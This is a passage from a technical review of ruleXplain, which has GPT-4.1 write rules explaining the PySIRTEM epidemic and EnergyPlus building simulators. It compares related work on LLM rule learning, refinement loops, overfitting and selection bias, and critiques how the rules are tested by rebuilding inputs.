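A better argument for the design is that the search pushes the inputs apart, so any feature they all still share may be one that the output depends on. If testing of people with symptoms stayed low for the first two weeks in all twenty schedules, that would be a clue. But the language model would need to be told how the search worked to recognise it, and the first prompt describes the examples only as coming from a simulation model. Somebody would also have to check the clue by running a schedule with high early testing.

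Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, where they learn temporal formulas from examples of what a system does, with no examples of what it doesn't do. A formula that is true of everything fits such data perfectly, so they prefer formulas that are short and allow as little other behaviour as possible. One of their algorithms also generates suitable negative examples as it runs. They work without negative examples because these are hard to observe in black-box systems. That reason doesn't apply to ruleXplain, because anyone with the simulator can get a different output by changing the input and running it again.

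### What contrasting examples add

The most useful contrast is a pair of runs that differ in one respect. To examine R1, an analyst could take a representative schedule with low testing of people with symptoms in the first three weekly values, raise those three values, keep the other 27 and run PySIRTEM again. If initial growth still appears in days 15 to 29, low testing was not necessary for it. If the growth disappears, the pair is evidence for the low-testing condition in R1's antecedent. Some pairs should change both testing rates together, since the effect of one may depend on the other. The same-output examples are also worth keeping because they show which changes cancel out.

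Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, chose examples that contrast the classes. They explained MiniRocket, a classifier that sorts time series into two or three classes, depending on the data set. From each class, they picked a few typical series. Each was a medoid, the real series in a group with the smallest total distance to the others. They showed these series to GPT-5.1 as labelled line plots, and GPT-5.1 wrote rules to separate the classes. The labels were the classifier's own decisions rather than the correct answers, so the rules were about the classifier.

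To test the rules, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.1 and had it predict the classifier's decisions on new series. For comparison, GPT-5.1 also made predictions from three examples per class, without the rules. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the classifier's decisions.

| Data set | Three examples per class, no rules | Rules from one example per class | Rules from three | Rules from five |
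|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 70 | 91 | 97 | 93 |
| UMD | 38 | 69 | 92 | 92 |
| ECG200 | 70 | 70 | 67 | 71 |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 | 58 | 60 | 57 | 47 |

The rules helped a lot on two data sets and not at all on the other two. In Chinatown, the classes differ at the start of the series, and the best ruleset used this difference, with early values averaging above about 0.1 in one class and below it in the other. In ECG200, the differences are spread over several parts of the curve, and the rules contained words like "often", "sharp" and "tends to", which are undefined, as SharpSpike and SlowRise are. In a study with 20 people, adding the rules to the plots raised accuracy on ECG200 only from 77.0 to 79.3 per cent, but average confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

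More examples did not reliably help. One per class was too few for UMD, while five made the rules for the Sony robot data worse. Martí-Pérez and colleagues suggest that redundant examples can blur the boundary between classes, which supports dropping near-duplicates, as ruleXplain does. Their experiment doesn't show how much contrast between classes helps, since they never had GPT-5.1 write rules from a single class. But GPT-5.1 probably couldn't have found the Chinatown rule that way, because the plots of one class would not have shown that the early values mattered more than the late ones.

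*LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (Zhang and Jain, 2026), from Amazon, also uses both sides of the distinction to be explained. Its rules flag anomalies in weekly stock data for individual products. Before a language model writes the first rules, it receives reasons why some series are anomalous and others normal, together with statistics for both groups. The model needs the statistics for normal products to set a sensible threshold, such as "current value at least 80".

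### Observing and experimenting

Contrasting examples can come from the researcher or from the language model itself, which can choose inputs and see what happens. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, compared these approaches on three kinds of black box whose inner workings they knew:

- 100 short programs that transform lists of integers, for example by returning the third element.
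- 46 formal languages, which are rules for generating strings. One of them produces some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
- An equation from economics that scores a basket of goods. The black box reveals only which of two baskets has the higher score, and the task is to work out the equation's weights and exponent.

Most of the experiments used GPT-4o. The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. All four are now old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models. GPT-4.1, which writes ruleXplain's rules, is about as old.

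In the passive condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 randomly chosen observations and had to describe the black box. Another version of GPT-4o graded the descriptions of programs and languages. For equations, the researchers calculated the error in the parameters directly. GPT-4o's performance levelled off at about 10 observations. The researchers compared it with Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible rule and updates it after every observation. Bayesian inference started behind GPT-4o on programs and languages but kept improving up to 100 observations. It had a considerable advantage, because the researchers gave it a set of possible rules that included the right one. Still, its improvement shows that the later observations contained information that GPT-4o failed to use.

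In the active condition, GPT-4o started with 10 observations and then had up to 50 rounds. In each round, it could submit a query, test a prediction or stop. Its descriptions improved on all three kinds of black box and kept improving with more rounds.

This could have happened simply because the chosen queries produced better data. To test this, Geng and colleagues used a control from psychology in which a "yoked" learner receives the data that an active learner collected. On all three kinds of black box, GPT-4o did worse with yoked data than when it made the queries itself. With GPT-4o's queries, Llama did about as well as with random observations or slightly better, but worse than with its own queries. The Bayesian programs didn't consistently benefit from GPT-4o's queries either. It seems that much of the benefit came from testing the language model's current hypothesis. However, the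 yoked condition also removed the analysis that GPT-4o had written between queries, so the control doesn't separate the benefit of choosing queries from the benefit of writing the analysis.

GPT-4o scored 50.8 on programs when it could freely discuss the data every five queries, and 43.4 when it made queries without discussion. When it had to write its current hypothesis as Python code instead, the score fell to 19.2. For the equation, it scored slightly higher with Python than with free discussion (39.9 against 38.0). The program results are a reason to let a language model analyse the data in ordinary prose first and convert its rules into code or temporal logic afterwards.

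Active queries did not help in a fourth task, working out the winning condition of a board game. For each query, GPT-4o had to set up a board, choose a move and predict the result, and the researchers suspect that this was too much to do at once. A query to PySIRTEM is also fairly demanding, since it consists of thirty numbers. It would be easier for the language model to request a change to an existing schedule, such as "double testing of people without symptoms in weeks 3 and 4", and have a program work out the numbers.

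Geng and colleagues then had two people classify 20 of the worst passive answers for each kind of black box. They found two types of failure, overcomplication (reading too much into the data) and overlooking (failing to use the data).

Of the 20 failures on programs, 17 were cases of overcomplication, while 16 of the 20 on the equation were cases of overlooking. The failures on formal languages were more evenly split, with 8 cases of overcomplication, 11 of overlooking and 1 that fitted neither type.

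In one case of overcomplication, the program returned the third element of a list, but GPT-4o answered that it sorted the list and returned the third smallest element. The first observation contradicts this, because the program returned 5 from a list beginning 97, 53, 5, in which 5 was the smallest number. In a case of overlooking, the strings consisted of three copies of the same sequence, and GPT-4o wrote only that they contained repeated patterns. For one equation, it gave weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, supposedly after testing various combinations, but the true weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4.

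Both failures are possible in ruleXplain. A ruleset that attributes every phase of an epidemic to a different combination of testing trends could well be overcomplicated if the infection rate explains most of the curve. The language model also has less to work with than GPT-4o had in the passive condition, because random observations at least have different outputs. The first ruleset comes entirely from passive observation, although ruleXplain later runs the simulator on inputs the language model wrote.

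### The first prompt

The first prompt contains the representative inputs as lists of numbers, the corresponding output and about a page of instructions. GPT-4.1 must divide the baseline output into phases, infer which input trends are "responsible" for each phase and fill in a table with one rule per row. It may use only the seven trends and five phases on the fixed lists. Each phase may appear only once, and the phases must cover the full timeline. The input windows must also join up to cover the whole run, in multiples of the input's time step.

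The table format makes the answers easy to read and compare, but the final rulesets break several of these requirements:

- PeakFormation appears twice in the PySIRTEM ruleset, in R2 and R6. With six rules and only five phase names, at least one repetition was unavoidable. In the EnergyPlus ruleset, Decline appears five times.
- The first output window for PySIRTEM opens on day 15, so the output in days 0 to 14 has no phase.
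- PySIRTEM's inputs change every 7 days, but the last window ends on day 100, which is not a multiple of 7.

Some of GPT-4.1's violations may have been unavoidable, because some of the requirements conflict with each other or with the data. If every effect comes after its cause, no input window can explain the first days of the output. Electricity use in a supermarket goes up and down every day, so a description of four days has to repeat itself. A short program could have caught all of these violations, and Biswas and colleagues would then have had to decide which requirements they wanted.

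Requiring full coverage is worse, because the language model must then find an input trend responsible for every phase and cannot answer that the inputs made no difference. If the infection rate alone causes the decline, the language model will still write a rule that attributes the decline to testing. Allowing the answer "no input trend explains this phase" would fix this, but the language model would need contrasting examples to use it sensibly.

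In the prompt, the user also specifies whether the relation between inputs and output is "direct" or "inverse". The researchers therefore supply perhaps the first thing anyone would want to learn from the rules, such as whether more testing leads to more or fewer infections. The language model could hardly infer this from the examples, since the output never changes. The same word also has to describe both inputs for the whole run, which is a poor fit for buildings because warmer weather can reduce electricity use for heating and increase it for cooling.

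The two sample rows that illustrate the table format may also have influenced the rules. The first sample row pairs Low with SlowRise, and so does R1 in the final PySIRTEM ruleset. This could be a coincidence, or Low and SlowRise might be the best description of the data. But the prompt shows the first two weekly values of two examples, and if these are real, they don't look much like a slow rise. Testing of people without symptoms goes from 0.06 to 0.23 in one example and from 0.05 to 0.19 in the other. The sample rows are also poor templates because they put the peak before the initial growth, and their output windows open before their input windows close. Rerunning the prompt with different sample rows would show whether R1 depends on them.

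Martí-Pérez and colleagues started with a much shorter prompt and got long, overlapping rules. In their final prompt, they tell GPT-5.1 to follow four steps: find where the classes differ, summarise the most informative features, write rules with one main idea each, and check that the rules separate the examples. They also tell it to exclude conditions that all classes share and to use the smallest set of rules that works. ruleXplain could not use this prompt without changing its examples, because they cover only one output and so give the model no classes to separate.

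### Hiding the names

The prompt labels the testing rates and infections only as X and Y and instructs GPT-4.1 to avoid domain-specific terms. This is a reasonable precaution, because a language model told that the data describe an epidemic could write plausible rules about testing and infections without using the numbers. Those rules might be true of epidemics in general but false of PySIRTEM.

The disguise is rather thin, though. The output is a daily series of whole numbers that starts at 15 and 12, and the permitted phases include "Resurgence". The table's column headings even label the inputs Xₛ and Xₐ, after "symptomatic" and "asymptomatic". Asking the language model to identify the data would be an easy way to test how well the disguise works.

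Hiding variable names does not remove the model's prior assumptions either. Geng and colleagues define overcomplication as falsely assuming prior knowledge about the black box. They found it most often when the black box was a program and the data were bare lists of integers. Programs often sort lists, and GPT-4o apparently didn't need variable names to propose sorting.

Meaningful names can also be useful. Song and colleagues found in 2024 that meaningful event names helped GPT, and the names also helped their own system, which used much smaller language models. They lowered that system's error rate by about 25 per cent on records of kitchen activities and of patients in intensive care. But these records described real events, for which general knowledge about kitchens and hospitals is mostly correct. A simulator may contain a mistake or an unusual assumption, in which case the same knowledge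 would mislead the language model writing the rules.

Zhang and Jain give their language models a lot of business context for labeling the stock data. For example, a sharp fall in the share of products that are out of stock looks unusual, but the curve alone doesn't show that it is good news. They want to capture what human experts would call an anomaly, so expert knowledge is part of what the rules should express. For a ruleset about PySIRTEM, expert knowledge can suggest hypotheses, but only tests against the simulator can confirm them.

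It would therefore be worth having the language model write the rules three times, once with anonymous variables, once with the real names, and once with the names of the two testing rates swapped. If the rules follow the swapped names instead of the numbers, the model is repeating what it already knew about testing. If the real names lead to rules that do better on new runs of the simulator, there is no reason to hide them. All three versions could include units, permitted ranges and the fact that testing changes only weekly, since these help the model read the data and reveal little about the effect of testing.

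### Numbers or plots

ruleXplain presents every series as a list of numbers. A single PySIRTEM example has 130 of them (thirty testing rates and 100 days of infections), and an EnergyPlus example has 300. Zhang and Jain use plots instead, for three reasons. Language models split numbers into fragments, which can introduce errors; human experts also find anomalies by looking at plots; and the same kind of plot works for many different metrics. These are plausible reasons, but the paper has no experiment that compares plots with numbers.

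Other researchers have compared plots with text, with mixed results. *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models* (2024) found that plots generally worked better for understanding time series. *KairosVL* (2026) reports the same for commercial models on real-world data, where models given text often copied out long stretches of numbers and sometimes ran out of space for an answer. A large, detailed plot took up only about 1,500 tokens, the word fragments used to measure the length of a model's input. In *TSRBench* (2026), however, plots and text worked about equally well with o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. The two formats often led to correct answers on different questions, but supplying both together brought no significant gain.

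The task seems to explain much of the disagreement. *TSRouter* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared formats across several models and 15 types of question. Plots were best for three of the four types that involved perceiving patterns, and text was best for predicting future values. Neither had a consistent advantage for reasoning. Models also may not use the plots they receive. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), removing the plot but keeping the numbers and background information barely changed the models' descriptions of the series. Printing the values on the plot helped, which suggests that the models were reading the numbers and largely ignoring the curve.

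Writing a ruleXplain rule involves both kinds of task. Recognising a dip followed by a rise depends on perceiving shape, so a plot should help. Deciding whether the rise began in week 6 or week 7, or whether a rate of 0.06 counts as Low, requires the numbers. The PySIRTEM series are short, so including both the plot and the numbers adds little to the prompt, but the results from *TSRBench* give little reason to expect a large improvement.

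Labelling the trends with code would be more reliable than depending on the language model's reading of the data. If code defines each trend, the same code can label every week of every example before the language model sees them. Zhang and Jain similarly calculate historical averages, trends and other statistics with ordinary Python and pass the results to the language model. For PySIRTEM, the prompt could contain a table of labelled weeks for each run, with the numbers beside them and a plot to show any shapes that the seven labels miss.

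## Refining the rules against the model

A language model's first rules usually run, but they often perform poorly. In *ARGOS*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write Python rules for detecting anomalies in the KPI data set, which contains monitoring data from five large internet companies. The model made 50 attempts for each series. Only 4.8 per cent of the rules had syntax errors, but the others had an average F1 score of 0.129, compared with 0.819 for the best deep-learning detector.

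F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of anomalies that the rule catches), and it is low if either is low. Gu and colleagues count an incident as caught if the rule flags any moment of it, but they count every flagged moment outside an incident as a false alarm. In their example, there are two incidents, and a detector catches both but also flags three normal moments. Its recall is 1, its precision is 2/5 and its F1 is 0.57. Other ways of counting give the same predictions an F1 anywhere from 0.36 to 1.00, so F1 scores from different papers are hard to compare.

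Some of the language model's rules were excellent. For one series, it proposed flagging any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, and that rule scored 0.99. But the average score was low, so a user who takes the first draft will usually get a bad rule. The experiments used models no newer than GPT-4o. Current models would probably do better, but their drafts would still need testing.

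ruleXplain, ARGOS and Amazon's system for stock data all put the language model in a loop. It proposes rules, a program tests them, and the results go into the next prompt.

### What goes into the next prompt

ruleXplain tests its rules indirectly. GPT-4.1 receives the ruleset, the example inputs and the baseline output. It must write a new input that follows the rules, differs from every example and leads to the baseline. For each output phase, it names the rule it applied and briefly justifies its numbers. The simulator then runs the input, and a program calculates the mean squared difference between the output and the baseline.

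If the difference is too large, GPT-4.1 gets back its input, the resulting output, the baseline and its previous rules. Its instructions are to look for mismatches in timing, size and shape, and to work out which input trends caused them, such as a trend that was too high, too early, too sharp or too brief. GPT-4.1 then has to update the rules "to better guide future input generation".

ARGOS divides the work among three agents, which are language models with different prompts. The detection agent writes a Python function that marks each moment in a series as normal or abnormal. If the function crashes on dummy data, the repair agent receives the error message and fixes the code. The review agent runs when a revision scores worse than the previous version on a validation set, labelled data used to check the rules during training. It receives both scores, the changes to the code and examples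 that only the old version labelled correctly. With all three agents, every rule ran, and the average F1 on test data rose by a factor of 3.8 on KPI, 11.3 on a data set from Yahoo and 1.2 on hardware data from Microsoft.

Amazon's loop gives the language model less specific feedback but a longer record of earlier attempts. A program counts the missed anomalies and false alarms, then classifies the rules as too cautious, too aggressive or faulty in some other way. The language model receives this diagnosis along with all earlier attempts, including the failures, so that it doesn't repeat changes that didn't help. If the rules are too cautious, it might lower a threshold from 80 to 70. Zhang and Jain compare the diagnosis to the gradient in ordinary machine learning, because it indicates the direction in which to change the rules.

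### Which revisions survive

| System | Which revision goes forward | When the loop stops |
|---|---|---|
| ruleXplain | The latest one, whether or not it is better | When the output is close enough to the baseline or the rounds run out |
| ARGOS | The best of five candidates on the validation set, if it is no worse than the previous rule | After a set number of rounds |
| Amazon | One with a higher F1 on the training data; each longer stage of learning counts only if the training and validation scores are close | At a target F1, after a maximum number of rounds or when progress stalls |

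Writing several candidates per round seems to work better than writing one. On KPI, ARGOS reached an F1 of 0.736 after eight rounds with five candidates each, compared with 0.682 after 40 rounds with one. The advantage was similar on the other two data sets. These are scores on the training data, so they may partly reflect a closer fit to that data. Refinement by a language model also helps more on some data sets than on others. In *RAD* (2026), it clearly improved rules from a conventional rule-mining method on one data set, but on two others the refined rules were only competitive with the originals.

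ruleXplain doesn't check whether a revision is better than the ruleset it replaces, and each ruleset is judged on a single input. Suppose that GPT-4.1 has a one in ten chance of writing a good enough input whatever the rules are. The chance of at least one success in ten rounds is then 65 per cent, and the loop would stop and present whatever ruleset it had at that point as the final one. Requiring three new inputs from the same ruleset to succeed would reduce the chance of a lucky pass to one in a thousand per ruleset.

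Biswas and colleagues find that the error falls over successive rounds for both PySIRTEM and EnergyPlus, and they take this as evidence that refining the rules works. But GPT-4.1 also sees its earlier inputs and their results, so it could be improving the inputs directly, without relying on the rules. One control would be to run the same loop without rules, showing GPT-4.1 its previous attempts and asking for a better input. If the error falls just as fast, the rules aren't responsible for the improvement. Even with this control, a low error would show only that the ruleset as a whole is useful for writing inputs, and individual rules could still be false.

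### What the refined rules describe

ARGOS can combine its rules with an existing detector. It trains one set of rules on the anomalies that the detector missed and another on its false alarms, then uses them to correct the detector's output. The table gives F1 scores on test data.

| Data set | Best other detector | ARGOS rules alone | Rules combined with a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPI (19 series) | 0.819 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
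| Yahoo (367 real and synthetic series) | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.810 |
| Microsoft (20 hardware metrics) | 0.724 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

The paper's text gives the combined system's score on the Microsoft data as 0.936, but the reported improvement of 28.3 per cent matches a score of 0.929. The averages also hide some failures, such as one KPI series on which the rules alone scored 0.67 and the existing detector scored 0.99. The combined system did at least as well as the detector on every series.

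The rules are fairly easy to read. One set flags any jump of more than 4,000 between neighbouring values, and any run of ten values all below 2,000 or above 15,000. This set caught an anomaly the detector had missed, which raised recall on that series from one third to two thirds.

ARGOS fits its rules to labelled anomalies, so they describe the labels rather than a detector. The rules trained on a detector's mistakes come closest to explaining that detector, because they describe where its output differs from the labels.

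Zhang and Jain tested Amazon's rules on 10,000 products with about a year of weekly data each. The labels marked 892 products as anomalous in the latest week. The rules had a recall of 91.0 per cent and a precision of 93.0 per cent, so they missed about 80 anomalies and raised about 60 false alarms. Their F1 was 92.0 per cent, compared with 81.9 for a method Amazon already used for whole product categories and 79.9 for the better of two deep-learning detectors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.0 when it judged the plots directly, but took about five hours, compared with four seconds for the rules. Amazon now uses the rules in production.

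The labels came from a panel of multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. Each model labeled each product's plot several times, and the majority label became its answer. A label counted only if all the models gave the same answer. People then reviewed samples, corrected the prompts where they found systematic problems, and set some thresholds themselves.

Since the test data got their labels the same way, the rules' score largely measures how well they mimic the panel. If the panel is the thing to be explained, 92.0 is a respectable fidelity score, whether or not the panel was right. The score is weaker evidence that the rules find real stock problems, because rules that copied the panel's mistakes would get credit for them. Claude Sonnet 4's score has the same weakness, since the model was apparently on the panel.

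Unanimous agreement does not rule out errors, because the models may make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent votes when they judged how pairs of sentences were related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Neither result is about plots of stock data, and the human review probably caught some shared errors. Requiring unanimity may also have removed the hardest products from the data, in which case the rules would do worse on the full range of products.

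ruleXplain has a better target in this respect. It compares its results with the simulator's own output, so there are no outside labels to confuse with the simulator's behaviour.

### Blaming the rules for other errors

ruleXplain's error can be large even when every rule is true. Suppose that a testing schedule satisfies the antecedents of the PySIRTEM rules and that every phase appears on time, but on each day 300 more people are infected than in the baseline. The mean squared error is 90,000, and GPT-4.1 may have to revise rules that were all correct. They never specified how many people would be infected.

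GPT-4.1 may also write an input that doesn't follow its own rules. For example, R3 requires a sharp spike in testing of people with symptoms. If GPT-4.1 raises the testing rate only slightly and the output is wrong, the run isn't evidence against R3. But the refinement prompt has GPT-4.1 find the input trends that caused the mismatch and update the rules, without the option of keeping the rules and writing a better input. A sound rule can therefore be lost because of a badly written input.

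*Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) tested two language models on puzzles in which they had to infer language rules from examples and write them down in words. When the models repeatedly refined their own rules, their results got much worse, often worse than when they answered without written rules. The paper suggests that models apply such rules inconsistently and lose details each time they rewrite them.

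A clear symptom of this problem is a rule that changes after a run in which its antecedent was false. Once the trend labels have numerical definitions, a program can check each input against the rules before the simulator runs it, and return any input that doesn't comply. Having a program write the inputs would be better still. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of rule learning with language models, points out that a deterministic solver can apply formal rules correctly, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step. A program could also generate hundreds of different inputs from one ruleset, which would show whether the rules or one particular set of numbers led to the baseline.

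ruleXplain uses failed runs mainly to steer the next input towards the baseline. They can also contradict a rule, because their outputs differ from the baseline's, unlike those of the examples in the first prompt. If a failed run's input satisfies R2's antecedent but no peak forms in days 29 to 43, R2 is false. If a peak forms in those days although the input doesn't satisfy the antecedent, the testing pattern in R2 isn't necessary for the peak. It would be better to store all the failed runs and check every revised rule against them. A search for inputs that violate a particular rule could add more runs to this set.

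### Hints that are not in the rules

Biswas and colleagues also added constraints to the language model's prompt by hand when they saw how an output differed from the baseline. One constraint was that the new output had a weaker resurgence, and another was that "the inputs should not oscillate". They added these gradually to avoid giving the model too many at once.

The hint about the resurgence is fairly harmless, because it describes a difference already in the data that a program could calculate. The hint about oscillation specifies what kind of input GPT-4.1 should write. It isn't part of the published ruleset, and PySIRTEM may not even need smooth inputs to produce the baseline. If the next input succeeds because of this hint, the rules will appear to contain information that they don't.

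If the rules depend on the hints, the error would be larger when a new conversation receives the final rules without them. A later experiment partly tests this by giving GPT-4.1 the rules but no examples. A fuller test would also try the hints without the rules. Biswas and colleagues want agents to add such hints automatically in future. That would save work, but the published explanation would still need to include the hints if the rules depend on them.

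### Scores that are too good

A loop can also produce rules that fit their training data and little else, most crudely by memorising the answers. ARGOS's prompt forbids the language model to hard-code the positions of anomalies, because a function that flagged those positions would be perfect on the examples but useless on new data. ruleXplain's template requires something similar to hard-coding, since every rule refers to fixed days of the run. Its loop also uses the same baseline throughout, so GPT-4.1 can reduce the error by fitting the windows and trends to that one curve.

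This kind of overfitting appears as a gap between the score on the data used for refinement and the score on other data. Amazon's loop checks for this gap by comparing the training and validation scores. Simple rules may be less prone to overfitting. Zhang and Jain trained two standard classifiers on the same labels, and both did worse than the rules when a holiday made demand spike across many products.

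Validation data stop being independent when the refinement loop uses them to choose between rules. Suppose that four rules are each right on 70 per cent of all possible runs, that their errors are unrelated, and that an analyst tests each on 20 runs. By chance, the best of the four will score about 80 per cent on average. The rules are equally accurate, so choosing the winner does no harm, but the analyst will probably overestimate its accuracy. With 2,000 runs, the winning score would average only about 71 per cent.

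In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in loops that refine prompts. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. They also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. The final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the fixed set than on the unused questions when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

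When the loops started from good instructions and used 16 questions, the average reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. In another set of runs, most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but these didn't improve the final results. Testing the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the estimated gains, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

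These experiments were about prompts, and the numbers could differ for rules. But the same kind of selection occurs in both anomaly-detection systems. Gu and colleagues ran ARGOS five times for each series and reported the best result. They had chosen the deep-learning detectors' settings on the training data, so those detectors didn't get five chances on the test data. Some of ARGOS's lead may therefore be luck, and the average of the five runs would have been a fairer comparison.

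Zhang and Jain generate several rulesets and choose the final one using what they call a "held-out test dataset", which they say ensures unbiased selection. This is a sensible way to choose, but it biases the chosen ruleset's score on that dataset upwards. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is the same dataset as the 10,000 products in the evaluation. If it is, the bias is probably small, because with 892 anomalies the standard error of the recall is only about one percentage point.

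The surest protection is to keep the final test data out of the loop. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), the loop scores each candidate on artificial anomalies that a program inserts into the training data, and it uses no real labels. The disadvantage is that the detector may learn the programmer's idea of an anomaly. Simulators make it much easier to keep the test data separate, because anyone can run PySIRTEM on new testing schedules after the rules are final. The loop could also use new runs in every round, so that a lucky score in one round doesn't carry over to the next.

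### Requiring a hypothesis that runs

Checking every revision against all earlier runs takes time and money, and a capable language model might not need to be told to do it. The best evidence on this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. The task resembles explaining a black box by experiment, except that every action counts towards the score. A score of 100 means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

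Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that wrote a Python simulation of each game, checked it against everything it had observed, simplified it and used it to plan. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58.1 on the 25 public games. That result didn't show which parts of the design helped, so Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions:

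- The text version had to keep a written description of how the game works.
- The program version also had to maintain a simulation of the game in code.
- The simplification version added regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification version also had a fixed structure for the code and tools that replayed all recorded actions. The simulation had to reproduce each recorded screen exactly.

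All four could write and run code whenever they wanted. The table gives their average scores.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Simply requiring a program did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it made the results worse. Maintaining the code may have taken effort away from playing the game. The version with verification scored highest in all four comparisons, sometimes by less than two points, and used roughly two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. A better model or more reasoning often affected the results more than the choice of version.

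In a follow-up with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the verification version scored 99.0 at extra high effort and the text version scored 92.3. At maximum effort, both versions completed all 183 levels, so the model could finish the games without the extra requirements. The requirements still made play more efficient, with the verification version scoring 98.8 and the text version 96.0.

Rodionov acknowledges several limits of the study. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so their training data may have included material about them. Each version played each game only once per setting, so chance could have affected the scores a lot. On one game, the verification version scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, while the text version scored 90.6. Verification also came with the fixed code structure and the extra tools, so the exact replay may not account for all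 of the improvement. A simulation that passes the replay matches the recorded actions but could still be wrong about any others.

The case for verifying rules about a simulator is stronger than it appears from these scores, because the rules are what ruleXplain is meant to produce. In ARC-AGI-3, a hypothesis only helps an agent play well, and the agent can win without leaving anything another person could check. Replaying ruleXplain's rules against stored runs would also take little computation, because it needs no new simulations and, once the labels have numerical definitions, no language model.

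## Testing rules by using them to rebuild inputs

Biswas and colleagues test ruleXplain's finished rules with the same procedure they use to refine them. In a reconstruction test like this, a reader (a person, a language model or a program) receives the ruleset and a target output and writes an input that follows the rules and should produce the target. The error is again the mean squared difference between the simulator's output for that input and the target.

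A low error shows that this reader, given everything in its prompt, could find at least one input that leads to the target. Determining how much the rules contributed requires a comparison.

### Results on the two simulators

In their first experiment, Biswas and colleagues have GPT-4.1 create inputs using the final ruleset, then plot the resulting outputs against the baseline. They report that the outputs closely match the baseline in timing and size for both simulators, and that the EnergyPlus inputs also reproduce the daily cycle in electricity use.

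This adds little, because a ruleset becomes final more or less when its error on this baseline is small. GPT-4.1 also had the representative examples in its prompt, so it could have written a good input by adjusting one of them and ignoring the rules.

The second experiment is more informative because it takes things out of the prompt. GPT-4.1 had to write an input for the same baseline under three conditions:

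- S1: no rules and no examples, only the target output and the permitted range of each input.
- S2: the final ruleset, without examples.
- S3: the final ruleset and the examples.

The outputs were least accurate in S1 and clearly more accurate in S2 on both simulators. Adding the examples in S3 helped slightly for PySIRTEM. For EnergyPlus, it made the result follow the baseline less flexibly, which Biswas and colleagues say may have been caused by overfitting to the examples. The paper plots these results as curves without a table of errors, so the improvement can't be quantified, and it doesn't report repeated runs.

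The improvement from S1 to S2 is still the best evidence in the paper for the rules. GPT-4.1 had no examples to copy in S2, yet it wrote better inputs for two very different systems. The rules therefore seem to contain usable information, even though nobody has defined their labels. They might well help someone who wants a testing schedule that leads to a particular infection curve.

But the prompts apparently differed in more than the rules. The published prompt for writing inputs from rules includes a statement that the relation between inputs and output is direct and may be delayed. It also includes instructions to divide the target into phases, work through them one by one and justify each choice. The S1 prompt has none of this, only an instruction to give the values straight away. Working through a problem in steps often helps a language model, so some of the improvement may come from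 the instructions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a better-controlled design for a related test, in which a predictor gets the same information twice and the only addition the second time is the explanation.

### A recipe for one input

Without its output columns, the PySIRTEM ruleset is a rough description of a single testing schedule. Testing of people with symptoms is low for two weeks and then moderate, after which it spikes, dips, rises, and so on to day 100. If this resembles one of the schedules that the optimiser found, then in S2 GPT-4.1 receives a rough description of a known solution. That description would help even if the spike in testing were unrelated to the end of the peak.

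*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) describes a similar shortcut in tests where a reader predicts a model's answer from an explanation. The reader may succeed because the explanation restates the answer. In a reconstruction test, the answer is the input, so a ruleset that just listed the thirty weekly testing rates of one example would pass perfectly without explaining anything.

The rules' consequents hardly matter in this test. Each rule applies on fixed dates, and together the antecedents cover the whole run, so a reader can write the full schedule without looking at the phases. This would be easy to check by deleting the output columns and running S2 again. If the error stays the same, the test does not measure any link between testing trends and phases of the epidemic.

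The timing results support the same conclusion. Key phases came at the right time in all three conditions, including S1. Biswas and colleagues suspect that, for PySIRTEM, this is due to the constant infection rate. The simulator's own paper makes this plausible. When Biswas and colleagues fitted PySIRTEM to data from Arizona, the infection rate peaked around weeks 10, 30 and 40, and reported cases rose after each peak. If "constant" means that every run used the same week-by-week infection rates, those rates determined much of the timing before GPT-4.1 chose any testing rates.

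This is a problem for the rules because their consequents specify little besides timing. R2 predicts that a peak forms between days 29 and 43, but not how high it is. If the peak was already on time in S1, the improvement in S2 must be mostly in the size and finer shape of the curve, which none of the consequents specify.

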